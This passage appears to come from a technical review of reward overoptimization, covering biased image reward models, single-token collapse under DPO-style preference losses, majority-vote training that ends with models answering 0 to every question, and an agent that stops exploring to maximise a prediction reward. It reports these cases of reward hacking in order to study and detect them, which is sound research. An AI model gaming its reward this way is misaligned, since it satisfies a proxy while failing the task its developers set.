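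Mannering and colleagues tested the effect of the reward without any such feedback. They used ReNO, which leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts each image's starting noise to raise the image's reward score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face". After 20 steps of optimizing for HPS-v2.1, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, as estimated by a separate model on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348.

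The generator was not trained here, so it could not have lost the ability to draw unattractive faces. The reward model scored attractive faces higher even though this contradicted the prompt. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also used ReNO and found that optimizing for HPS or ImageReward made images of diverse people converge on images of White people.

Different rewards also lead to different styles. Hong and colleagues trained another image generator, Janus-Pro, on several rewards. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images, while a reward based on an object detector produced simple scenes with an object in the center, and the images became less varied and less realistic. This suggests that the training process alone doesn't determine the style.

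The bias seems to come from people as well as from the model. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank faces and told them the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even when asked to judge image quality, participants tended to give higher ranks to the real faces they found more attractive. HPS-v2.1 may have learned its annotators' taste quite accurately and then applied it to prompts that called for something else. The newer HPSv3 has similar problems. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows it scoring one color image above a black-and-white one although the prompt specified black and white. *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) found that it favored clean images over deliberately ugly photographs, even though the prompt had requested the ugly style.

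### Dependence on the starting generator

Training on the same reward can improve one generator and damage another. When Xue and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561, close to what Chen and colleagues later found. When they trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older and weaker generator, its GenEval score rose from 0.421 to 0.521. The two generators finished with similar HPS-v2.1 scores, 0.372 and 0.365. This may be a coincidence, but it would also be consistent with HPS-v2.1 pushing both toward similar images that were better than Stable Diffusion's original output and worse than FLUX's.

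*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found a similar difference between two models that fill in missing parts of images. HPSv2 gives higher scores to images with bright light, rich detail and vivid color. Training on it made BrushNet's already vibrant images unnaturally vibrant, but made FLUX.1 Fill's plain images more pleasing.

Diversity can also collapse without a fall in quality scores. In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments, training on PickScore, another model of human preferences, without a KL penalty made visual diversity collapse but did not lower any of four automatic quality scores. With a suitable penalty, the model reached the same reward and kept its diversity, although training took longer. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Chen and colleagues took their Flow-GRPO settings from a stable configuration for PickScore, so a penalty tuned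 for HPS-v2.1 might have prevented some of the collapse they measured.

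## Preference optimization that ends in one repeated word

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model for it to exploit. In extreme cases the policy writes one word over and over, even as it gets better at ranking good answers above bad ones. Other policies lose as much quality without repeating themselves.

### Training on preference pairs

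The best-known of these methods is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty and turned it around to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal:

R(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which then applies to the policy itself:

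−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as an implicit reward. At β = 0.1, a policy that doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss would be the same if the chosen response fell to a tenth of its original probability and the rejected one to a fortieth, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. In that case, the policy would have become more likely to write something that no annotator had compared.

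SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed as a simpler alternative, drops the reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and the chosen response has to lead by a margin γ:

−log σ(β log π(chosen)/|chosen| − β log π(rejected)/|rejected| − γ)

where |chosen| and |rejected| are the lengths in tokens. SimPO beat DPO on most of their chat benchmarks. However, they warned that without a reference model a policy might reach a low loss "but degenerate", although they saw no such collapse with proper tuning.

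### Overoptimization without a reward model

The proxy reward in these methods is the implicit reward. Developers often track it through ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs where the policy gives the chosen response the higher implicit reward. The gold reward is still the quality of the text the policy generates. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure this directly, because the policy didn't generate the responses in the held-out pairs.

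When Meng and colleagues increased SimPO's margin γ, ranking accuracy kept rising, but the win rate on a chat benchmark rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar rise and fall in GPT-4-judged win rates on Reddit summaries as policies trained with DPO and two related losses moved away from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate.

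The same study uses a prompt with three possible answers to show why the loss allows this. Suppose one annotator prefers the first answer to the second and another prefers the second to the first. If the reference model favors neither, the loss is lowest whenever the policy gives these two answers equal probability. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them 50% as for one that gives both the same tiny probability and nearly always produces the third answer, which nobody rated.

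In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. It can be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but variants such as "yes" became more likely. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, training a chat model to prefer refusals of unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74% to 33%. Displacement was worst when the model's hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses were similar.

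Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, blame the missing Z, because neither loss keeps the total probability of the two responses fixed. Suppose answers A, B and C start at 40%, 30% and 30%, and an annotator prefers B to A. A policy that moves to 10%, 20% and 70% has learned to favor B over A, but it now usually answers C. Their remedy penalizes changes in the combined probability of A and B. It reduced displacement under DPO, but in a later experiment it did not prevent the worst outcome.

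### Near-perfect ranking and one repeated token

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained Llama-2-7B on 5,383 lists about driving, each with four responses ranked by the severity of their physical consequences. Their loss was like SimPO's without the margin, extended from pairs to lists. On 600 unseen lists, the policy gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But almost every text it generated degenerated into repeating "textt", a token to which the model had assigned an extremely low probability before preference training.

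Li and colleagues repeated the training on 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 collapsed within six times the original training budget. Twelve converged on a single token, while most samples from the other two cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Three models did not meet the criterion for collapse, but two of them were tested only up to three times the budget. The researchers also predicted from earlier runs that Llama-2-7B would collapse between steps 200 and 300 when they trained all its weights instead of a small add-on, and it collapsed at step 250.

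The 14 collapsed models include some whose samples looked mostly normal. Li and colleagues had the trained models read rejected responses and measured which tokens gained the probability that other tokens had lost in training. They counted a collapse if one token gained most of that probability, or if most samples degenerated. In three of the 14 models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, at most 22% of samples were repetitive by either of two measures, so a developer who checked only sample diversity might have missed the collapse. Measures of repetition can miss a collapse that begins only after the visible answer ends, or one that produces ever-changing text such as a long file path.

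### A shift shared by good and bad answers

At each position in a text, a language model computes a vector called the final hidden state. The output layer compares this vector with a stored vector for each token, which gives the token a score called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. Li and colleagues ran the trained and base models on the same responses and split the change in the hidden state at position t into two parts:

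change at position t = b + r_t

Here b is the average change over all positions and many rejected responses, and r_t is the remainder at position t. The shift b was nearly the same for every prompt. It was also similar for chosen and rejected responses, with cosine similarities between 0.83 and 0.996.

A shift that raises the logit of "textt" everywhere lowers the probability of the words in good and bad answers alike. When Li and colleagues added b to the base model's hidden states in the driving experiment, the average log-probability fell by 65.1 nats per token for the best responses and 65.2 for the others. The loss hardly changes because it depends only on the difference between responses. Across four collapsing runs, the shift lowered both log-probabilities by 15 to 65 nats but changed the margin in an average list by only 0.2 to 2.7.

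This better explains why the loss fails to stop the shift than why the shift grows. Fine-tuning on good answers alone, without ranking, also produced a shared shift, but that shift raised no token's logit by more than 3.4. The ranking loss seems to determine the direction of the shift. Tokens with unusually large stored vectors are the most exposed because the same shift raises their logits more.

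Most of the tokens that came to dominate the output in the driving experiments never appeared in the training text. They therefore arose differently from ChatGPT's goblins, which OpenAI traced to a reward that favored them. No annotator had a chance to prefer "textt", so searching the preference data for it would not reveal the cause.

### The threshold for a collapse

The repeated token takes over at a position when the shift outweighs the base model's preference against it. Let m be the base model's logit for its favorite token minus its logit for the candidate token. Let g be how much more the shift raises the candidate than the favorite. With only the shift added to the base model, the candidate wins if

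g/m > 1

Li and colleagues call this ratio the dose. Suppose m is 20 nats, so the favorite starts out nearly 500 million times as likely as the candidate. At a dose of 0.75, the favorite is still about 150 times as likely, so a reader would rarely see the candidate, but by a dose of 1.25 the candidate is about 150 times as likely as the favorite. Token entropy would hardly change for most of this process, so it would give little warning of the reversal.

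The threshold is simple arithmetic when the shift acts alone, but in a trained model the remainder r_t can strengthen or weaken the shift's effect. Li and colleagues therefore checked 510 snapshots from ten collapsing models. When the median dose was below 1, the repeated token was never the most likely token at more than half of positions. But a dose above 1 did not guarantee a collapse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the median dose for the token "e" reached 2.75, but "e" was the most likely token at only 29% of positions, and the samples stayed nearly as fluent as the base model's.

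Four interventions tested whether the shift causes the collapse:

1. **Separating the two parts.** Adding only b to the base model's hidden states made the repeated token the most likely one at nearly every position in rejected responses. Adding only r_t rarely did.
2. **Hiding the shift from the loss.** Li and colleagues subtracted b from the hidden states when computing the scores of rejected responses during training. The Llama-2 driving model then did not collapse, although most of the shift's length remained.
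3. **Transplanting it.** Adding b to an untrained base model made the token dominate on every held-out prompt, while random shifts of the same length did not. When they removed only the part of b that raised that token, the model collapsed onto another one.
4. **Removing it.** Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits of the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced degenerate outputs from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. The model continued text normally again, but it still did not produce the answer format, which it had never learned.

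Together, these results are strong evidence that the shift causes the repetition. Blocking one token would not be a reliable fix. When Li and colleagues suppressed only the repeated token's logit in the collapsed model, 22% of outputs still degenerated because another rare token took its place.

### How long each loss keeps pushing

Preference optimization can degenerate if the loss does not weaken once a pair is in the right order. In an early example, Rafailov and colleagues used such a loss as a baseline for DPO, raising the log-probability of chosen responses and lowering that of rejected ones. The resulting policy filled its summaries with the word "when".

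DPO and SimPO nearly stop widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once the chosen response is far enough ahead. Li and colleagues place this point at a scaled margin of 5, because the pressure to widen the gap has then fallen to about 1% of its starting value. A loss that averages over tokens requires a lead of 5/β nats per token, or 42 nats at their main setting of β = 0.12. That exceeds the base model's typical preference against the repeated token. SimPO requires about 2.4 nats per token with β = 2.5 and γ = 1. DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so at β = 0.1 it needs only about 0.3 nats per token for a 182-token response.

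They compared these losses on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences. The last column is the share of 300 held-out prompts on which Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the trained model's answer higher than the starting model's. The standard training length was three passes over the data.

| Loss and starting model | Budget | Median dose | Repetitive or nearly empty samples | Preferred to starting model |
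|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss, Llama-2-7B | standard | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B | standard | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all weights | standard | 0.33 | 0.7% | 10% |
| SimPO, Llama-2-7B, all weights | triple | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | standard | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO, Llama-2-7B | triple | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | standard | 0.15 | 1.3% | 63% |
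| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | triple | 0.19 | 0% | 34% |

The 14 collapses in 17 models came from the per-token loss, so they do not show how often ordinary DPO or SimPO fails. DPO's low required lead seems to explain its resistance to collapse better than its reference model does, because adding a reference model to the per-token loss still left 99% of samples degenerate.

### Lost quality without repetition

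Llama-2-7B trained with SimPO at its usual β and γ wrote strings of unrelated words instead of collapsing onto one token. The reward model scored the original model's answers higher on about nine prompts in ten. Training had spread the freed probability over many tokens, with only 0.4% going to the leading one. Counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the problem, and the text would probably have scored as varied on a measure such as distinct n-grams.

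Li and colleagues detected the loss of coherence by measuring how improbable each sample was under the base model. Text from the SimPO models had a negative log-probability of 3.1 to 4.3 nats per token. When they added only SimPO's shared shift to the base model, its text averaged about 0.6 nats per token and, when it failed, fell into ordinary repetition. The shift therefore explains the one-word collapse but not the loss of coherence, whose cause remains unclear.

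The starting model matters a great deal. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they credited a small learning rate with keeping the policy close to its starting point. In the failing runs, Li and colleagues started from a base model and trained the add-on at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. But SimPO also failed when they trained all weights at 10⁻⁶, and DPO improved the same base model, so neither difference fully explains the failures. When Li and colleagues started from Meng and colleagues' own fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and used their settings, SimPO improved on the starting model at the standard budget.

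Repetition is a poor early warning because most of the quality was lost before diversity fell. In the runs that trained all of Llama-2's weights with SimPO, the judge already preferred the base model's answers on 90% of prompts when only 0.7% of samples were repetitive. With triple the budget, 80% of samples were repetitive. However, these were two separate runs, not two points in the same run.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, had earlier found two similar patterns of declining quality. They trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and measured the entropy among the ten most likely next tokens. Under DPO and a related loss, this entropy rose at first, then often began to fall when win rate peaked. Under a third loss, entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the policy increasingly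 generated tokens from outside the top ten.

Under DPO, the number of distinct n-grams across prompts kept increasing even after quality began to fall. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, but this would miss failures in which entropy keeps rising. For those, a fall in the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens would be a better warning sign.

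### Ranking accuracy against outside judges

Li and colleagues compared 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback and found that the more accurately a run ranked held-out pairs, the less often its answers tended to score higher than the base model's on outside reward models. The rank correlation was −0.78 with Skywork-Reward-V2 and −0.79 with ArmoRM.

Much of this correlation comes from differences between loss functions. The five runs with the lowest ranking accuracy, 63% or 64%, used DPO or an added term that trained the policy to imitate chosen responses. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored their answers higher on 64% to 68% of prompts, while only one of the other twelve runs exceeded 26%. The correlation is therefore good evidence against choosing between training methods by ranking accuracy, but it does not show that writing gets worse whenever ranking improves within a run.

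The two SimPO runs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B make a cleaner comparison, because they differed mainly in training length. Tripling the training budget raised ranking accuracy from 67% to 75%, but the share of prompts on which the judges preferred the trained model's answer fell from 63% to 34% for one judge and from 65% to 33% for the other. This fits the definition of overoptimization, even though there was almost no repetition at either budget.

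Neither judge is a perfect gold reward. One Llama-2 model had collapsed into repeating the space character, yet ArmoRM scored its output higher than the base model's on 45% of prompts, and Skywork-Reward-V2 did so on 24%. The judges' training data may not have included such text. Their agreement is more convincing for the longer SimPO run from Llama-3-8B, where both scored the starting model's output higher about two thirds of the time.

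On the driving lists, Li and colleagues combined the second intervention with the imitation term and penalties on the shift. This prevented a collapse in four base models at up to triple the budget, with almost no loss of ranking accuracy. Im and colleagues' remedy, by contrast, left 78% of the freed probability on one token. But controlling the shift does not by itself produce good answers. On UltraFeedback, it gave a win rate of only 17% without the imitation term. Adding the term raised the win rate to 65%, and the term alone achieved 64%.

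The win rate also tended to be higher when more of the freed probability stayed on the base model's ten most likely tokens. The correlation was 0.74 with Skywork-Reward-V2 and 0.87 with ArmoRM. This measure can reflect both kinds of failure, because probability can move from those ten tokens to a single rare token or spread across thousands.

### A warning before the repetition

The shift can reveal a coming collapse before the repeated token appears in samples. Li and colleagues took snapshots of nine collapsing models every 50 steps and listed the eight tokens whose logits the shift raised most. In seven of the nine, the token that eventually took over entered this list up to 1,200 steps before it did so, when ranking accuracy had long since leveled off. The takeover itself took only 100 to 300 steps.

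They read this sign only from completed runs, when they already knew which token to look for. Every model, including those that never collapse, has eight most-raised tokens, so a developer could not treat a token's presence on the list as an alarm. The median dose is more specific, and it passed 1 before the takeover in all nine models. But it also passed 1 in Llama-3.2-3B, which stayed fluent, so it would sometimes give a false alarm.

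The length of the shift is less useful, because it was greater (114) in the standard SimPO run, where no token dominated, than in the run where 99% of samples degenerated (84). The dose would have separated those two runs, but it would not have flagged the SimPO model that wrote strings of unrelated words.

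## Rewards for agreement and the model that always answers zero

Some training methods reward sameness on purpose, whereas the preference-trained models repeated "textt" by accident. A developer who has mathematics questions but no answer key can sample several solutions to each question, treat the most common final answer as the label, and give a reward of 1 to every solution that matches it. This works to the extent that the model's most common answer is right. The proxy reward is computed by counting answers, not by a learned reward model, and the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. A policy can raise the proxy reward just by giving the same answer more often, so losing diversity can itself be a way to exploit the proxy.

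### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, and of eight sampled solutions, five end in 15, two in 12 and one in 9. The vote makes 15 the label, so the average reward is 0.625. GRPO compares each solution's reward with that average. The five solutions ending in 15 score 0.375 above it, and the other three, including both correct ones, score 0.625 below it. The update therefore makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely.

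He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculated where repeated updates lead. In each round, they apply the formula for the optimal policy with the current policy in place of the reference model, so the majority answer's odds grow by a factor of e^(1/β), where β is again the weight on the KL penalty. With β = 1 and starting probabilities equal to the shares in the sample, the example develops like this if 15 wins every vote:

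| Round | Probability of 15 (average reward) | Probability of 12 (accuracy) | Chance that all eight answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.63 | 0.25 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 79% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 92% |

Once all eight solutions agree, each earns the average reward, so the question no longer contributes to the update. The proxy has reached its maximum while accuracy is close to zero.

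The general result is that the majority answer's probability converges to 1, and the combined probability of all other answers shrinks by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. He and colleagues assume that the same answer wins every vote, which is likely with many samples, and that every update raises its probability. The second assumption is slightly too weak as stated, because the probability could keep rising in ever smaller steps and level off below 1, for example at 0.7. The rate applies to a policy that fully optimizes each round's reward, but real training takes only one step per round.

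The result applies to final answers. The reasoning can stay varied after the answers become identical, because equally rewarded solutions keep their relative probabilities.

### Rewards for confidence

Some methods reward the policy for confidence instead of using a vote. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Other methods reward low token entropy or a high probability for the whole response. When the reward is for low token entropy, a fall in entropy raises the proxy by definition, so it is not independent evidence about quality.

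The policy can exploit each version in a different way. Rewarding the probability of a whole response favors short responses, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities. At 90% per token, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, while a 100-token response has 0.003%. Rewarding low average entropy favors repetition. If a 100-token solution averages 0.5 nats per token and the policy then adds 900 repetitive tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to 0.06 nats.

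Both exploits appeared when He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on five label-free rewards. The whole-response reward made answers too short, and the two entropy rewards made them repetitive. The model declined most slowly under self-certainty and majority voting, but even with the most stable settings it collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using one of the entropy rewards. In 22 cases, training strengthened whatever answer the model had started with, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

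### Zero for every question

A model that settled on its initial answer to each question would still give different answers to different questions, but longer runs have ended with the model giving the same answer to everything. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B on physics, chemistry and biology questions. They took each vote over 16 solutions and used eight of them for the update. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, the policy answered 0 to every question.

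The reasoning before the answer was often sound. In one of the two solutions printed in the paper, the policy correctly calculated that a mixture needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed. Both solutions then gave 0 as the final answer and earned the full reward, because all the other solutions to those questions also gave 0.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from mathematics. A policy trained by majority voting reduced an expression to 109/33, correctly added the two numbers to get 142, and then answered 0.

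The collapse looked different in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition-style problems, with 32 solutions per vote. For the first 400 to 600 steps, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did with true labels. Accuracy then fell at the same time as the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model jumped. The collapsed policy wrote nearly random tokens followed by the same template answer, almost regardless of the question.

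Shafayat and colleagues point out that a model can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every question. A model that always answers correctly also earns the maximum, but the constant answer is probably easier to learn.

The convergence theorem does not explain this outcome, because it treats each question separately and assumes that the majority answer never changes. In the *Co-rewarding* experiments, the accuracy of the voted labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, so the majority answers must have changed. Since all questions share one set of model weights, a response pattern that is rewarded on some questions can spread to the rest.

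Token entropy would have been an unreliable sign of these collapses, and the repeated final answer was more consistent. In the runs by He and colleagues, entropy fell faster under voting than under true labels, but the random tokens that Shafayat and colleagues found had very high entropy.

### Agreement within a question and across questions

Agreement among a model's answers to one question is weak evidence that it is exploiting the reward, because a good solver also gives the same answer every time, and entropy falls in training with verified rewards too.

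Giving the same answer to many questions is much stronger evidence, because the questions have different correct answers. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the answer 0, and a policy answers 0 to 950 of them. At most 30 of those answers can be right, so even if the policy solves the other 50 questions, its accuracy cannot exceed 8%. A developer who knows roughly how often 0 is correct can estimate this limit without an answer key. The limit is much less informative for yes-or-no questions, where half the correct answers may be the same.

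The developer would have to compare final answers rather than whole outputs, though. The sucrose and wheel solutions reach the same answer but discuss different things, so their embeddings would probably show healthy across-prompt diversity.

Rahman and colleagues trained models on true labels for only eight questions and found another reason to be careful with diversity measures. On mathematics, Llama models kept more varied reasoning than Qwen models but improved less on new questions. Llama's reasoning often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was correct. Only diversity among responses whose reasoning supported the answer predicted which models would improve.

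### Majority share as a monitor

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked the majority share, the fraction of sampled solutions that give the winning answer. In the example with eight solutions, it starts at 0.625. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, once with voting and once with true labels. The share rose much faster under voting. After the share reached its ceiling, accuracy leveled off at around step 125.

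Under plain majority voting, however, the majority share is identical to the average reward, so monitoring it gives no information beyond the reward curve. Only the comparison with true labels was informative, and a developer without labels cannot make it. A fast rise in the share is also not necessarily harmful. In the main results of Yang and colleagues, voting raised accuracy on the competition problems from 7.5% to 22.1%, so stopping training when the share rose quickly could have ended a useful run.

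They also reduced the weight of questions that received very few different answers. With 32 solutions per question, this would apply to questions with three or fewer different answers. Combined with a better voting method, the change raised average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 51.6% to 53.3%. The penalty has no effect once a question's answers are unanimous, because that question no longer contributes to training.

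A few true labels would help more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest checking accuracy on a small labeled set and stopping when it peaks.

### Accuracy losses and two remedies

*Co-rewarding* tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out mathematics questions during training. Accuracy eventually collapsed when the reward was majority voting, low entropy or self-certainty, whether the training questions came from the standard MATH problem set or from DAPO.

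The final test scores depended heavily on the training questions. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on MATH, it scored 90.1% on a set of grade-school problems with voting, about the same as the 89.8% it scored with true labels. When it was trained on DAPO, it scored only 64.1% with voting, against 85.1% with true labels. DAPO's problems are harder, so the majority answer may have been wrong more often.

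The study tested two main remedies. The first rewrites each question and uses the vote on one version to label the other. A policy that answers 0 to both versions would still earn the full reward, and training with this remedy did collapse on DAPO. The second takes votes from a teacher model whose weights slowly follow the policy's. A slow teacher could also learn to give a constant answer, but training stayed stable in these runs, and the score on the grade-school problems after training on DAPO rose to 91.9%.

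### When wrong votes cancel out

Voting reinforces the majority answer even when it is wrong, so it is surprising that it ever works almost as well as true labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that following one question at a time is misleading. Each update combines the changes from a whole batch of questions, and a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

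When the majority is right, training on its vote changes the model in the same way as training on the true label. When it is wrong, the errors on different questions may point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A hundred errors of equal size add up to about ten times one error if their directions are unrelated, compared with a hundred times if they all point the same way. A larger batch therefore reduces unrelated errors relative to the correct signal but does not remove shared ones.

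To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared updates for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After correcting for sampling noise, they estimated the cosine between the voting and true-label updates at 0.997 to 1.013. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, and noise can push an estimate above 1. They then corrupted the true rewards for one model. Flipping 20% of them at random left the cosine at 1.01, but flipping 20% according to response length reduced it to 0.29, and at 31% the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. The update from an off-the-shelf reward model had a cosine of 0.98. They attribute this small but measurable shortfall to the reward model's preference for certain kinds of response on every question.

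This account also explains how a policy can improve on questions it did not train on. In the voting run, 66 hard test problems started with a wrong majority answer. By step 20, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them. He and colleagues had found something similar when they trained a model separately on each of six problems where its most confident answer was mostly wrong. Each time, the model learned to solve two other problems.

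True labels still worked better than voting. By step 20, they had raised the accuracy of a 64-solution vote on a standard mathematics test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for voting. The results cover only the first 20 steps, whereas the collapses in the other studies took hundreds. Over the nine steps Wilson and colleagues checked, the errors were already accumulating slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

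A constant answer is an extreme case of shared error. If 0 wins the vote on many questions, every wrong label pushes the policy toward 0, and the errors no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh, varied questions because errors can build up when a policy sees the same questions repeatedly. But He and colleagues found that training on a small set of questions avoided collapse, apparently because the changes stayed local to those questions. The safest number of questions for a long run is still unclear.

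## Entropy as an alarm in the training of agents

A policy that answers 0 to every question earns the full reward for agreement by making its own answers predictable. An agent, which takes a series of actions and observes the result of each, can also make its surroundings predictable, for example by staying in one place. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents that did this and tested whether falling entropy could have given a warning. The title refers to the puzzle of why people don't stay in a dark room if, as some theories hold, the brain tries to minimize surprise.

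### A small reward for accurate predictions

Most of the experiments used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating food and putting it away. The agent earns 10 points if it finishes the task within 50 steps and nothing otherwise. Because successes are rare early in training, developers often add smaller rewards along the way. Wang had the agent predict a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program scored the prediction against the actual observation, using a fixed rule that gave a score Φ between 0 and 1, so the agent had no learned reward model to exploit.

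The extra reward at step t was the change in this score, multiplied by a small weight λ of 0.1:

r(t) = λ(Φ(t) − Φ(t − 1))

If the scores are 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.05, −0.03 and 0.02. They add up to 0.04, which is 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first. The total for an episode can therefore never exceed 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

### How normalization amplified the reward

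Despite this limit, every ALFWorld run that kept the prediction reward under standard GRPO ended with a success rate at or near zero. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

If four attempts at a task all fail and receive prediction rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.022, and the attempt with the best prediction gets a normalized reward of 1.34. If one of the four had succeeded, the standard deviation would have been about 4.3. The successful attempt would have received about 1.73, and a difference of 0.02 between two failed attempts would have shrunk to 0.005. When every attempt fails, GRPO therefore reinforces accurate prediction almost as strongly as it would otherwise reinforce success.

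A smaller λ does not help, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. Wang tried λ values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs collapsed, each with a largest normalized reward between 7 and 9. These rewards could exceed the 1.34 in the example because Wang's software normalized over every step of the four attempts, up to 200 values at once. The limit of 0.1 points per episode was also irrelevant, because the software normalized the rewards for single steps and never used their sum.

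The process then reinforced itself. Familiar places are easier to predict, so the agent explored less and failed more often, which produced more groups with no success. In one run, the share of such groups rose from about half to 100%. In the main run, the success rate of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters reached 34% at step 25, began to decline around step 45 and was zero from step 85, by which time the model's predictions were perfect. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended the same way.

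Two further runs support this explanation. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the 4-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 51.6%, close to the 49.5% it achieved with no prediction reward. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed also prevented the collapse, but the success rate reached only 39.6%.

This failure differs from overoptimization as defined earlier. The total reward includes 10 points for each success, so it must have fallen along with the success rate. Prediction accuracy rose because normalization had made it the main target. A developer who tracks the success rate will eventually see the problem, so an entropy alarm is useful only if it gives an earlier warning.

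### What the collapsed agent did

Wang replayed 12 episodes with a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 12 with a healthy agent of the same size:

| | Healthy agent | Collapsed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over visited locations | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Locations visited per episode | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| Consecutive actions that repeat | 21% | 93% |
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |

If the entropies are in nats, an agent that spent about 98% of its time in one place and 2% in another would have an entropy of 0.09. The collapsed agent used all 50 steps of each episode and solved nothing. But it made far fewer invalid actions than the healthy agent, and all its predictions were in the required format, so it would have looked like the better agent in a formatting check.

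Its behavior had clearly lost diversity, but after the collapse, token entropy rose again in all three model sizes, to between 0.39 and 0.52, while success stayed at zero. Wang continued one run for 120 steps after its collapse, gradually reduced λ to zero in another, and removed the division from a third once it had collapsed. None of them recovered. By then every attempt failed and every prediction was right, so the rewards contained almost no differences to learn from.

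Counts of visited locations or repeated actions would have described this agent better than token entropy did. But Wang measured these counts only after the collapse, so the comparison cannot show how early they would have given a warning.

### Low entropy in runs that did not collapse

Token entropy fell before the collapses, but it also fell in runs that did well. These five runs show how poorly it matched the outcome:

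| Run | Token entropy | Success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation (4 billion parameters) | dipped to 0.095 | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, normalized separately and capped (4 billion) | dipped to 0.094 | 31.2% |
| Supervised training on the next observation (4 billion) | dipped to 0.04 | 69.3% |
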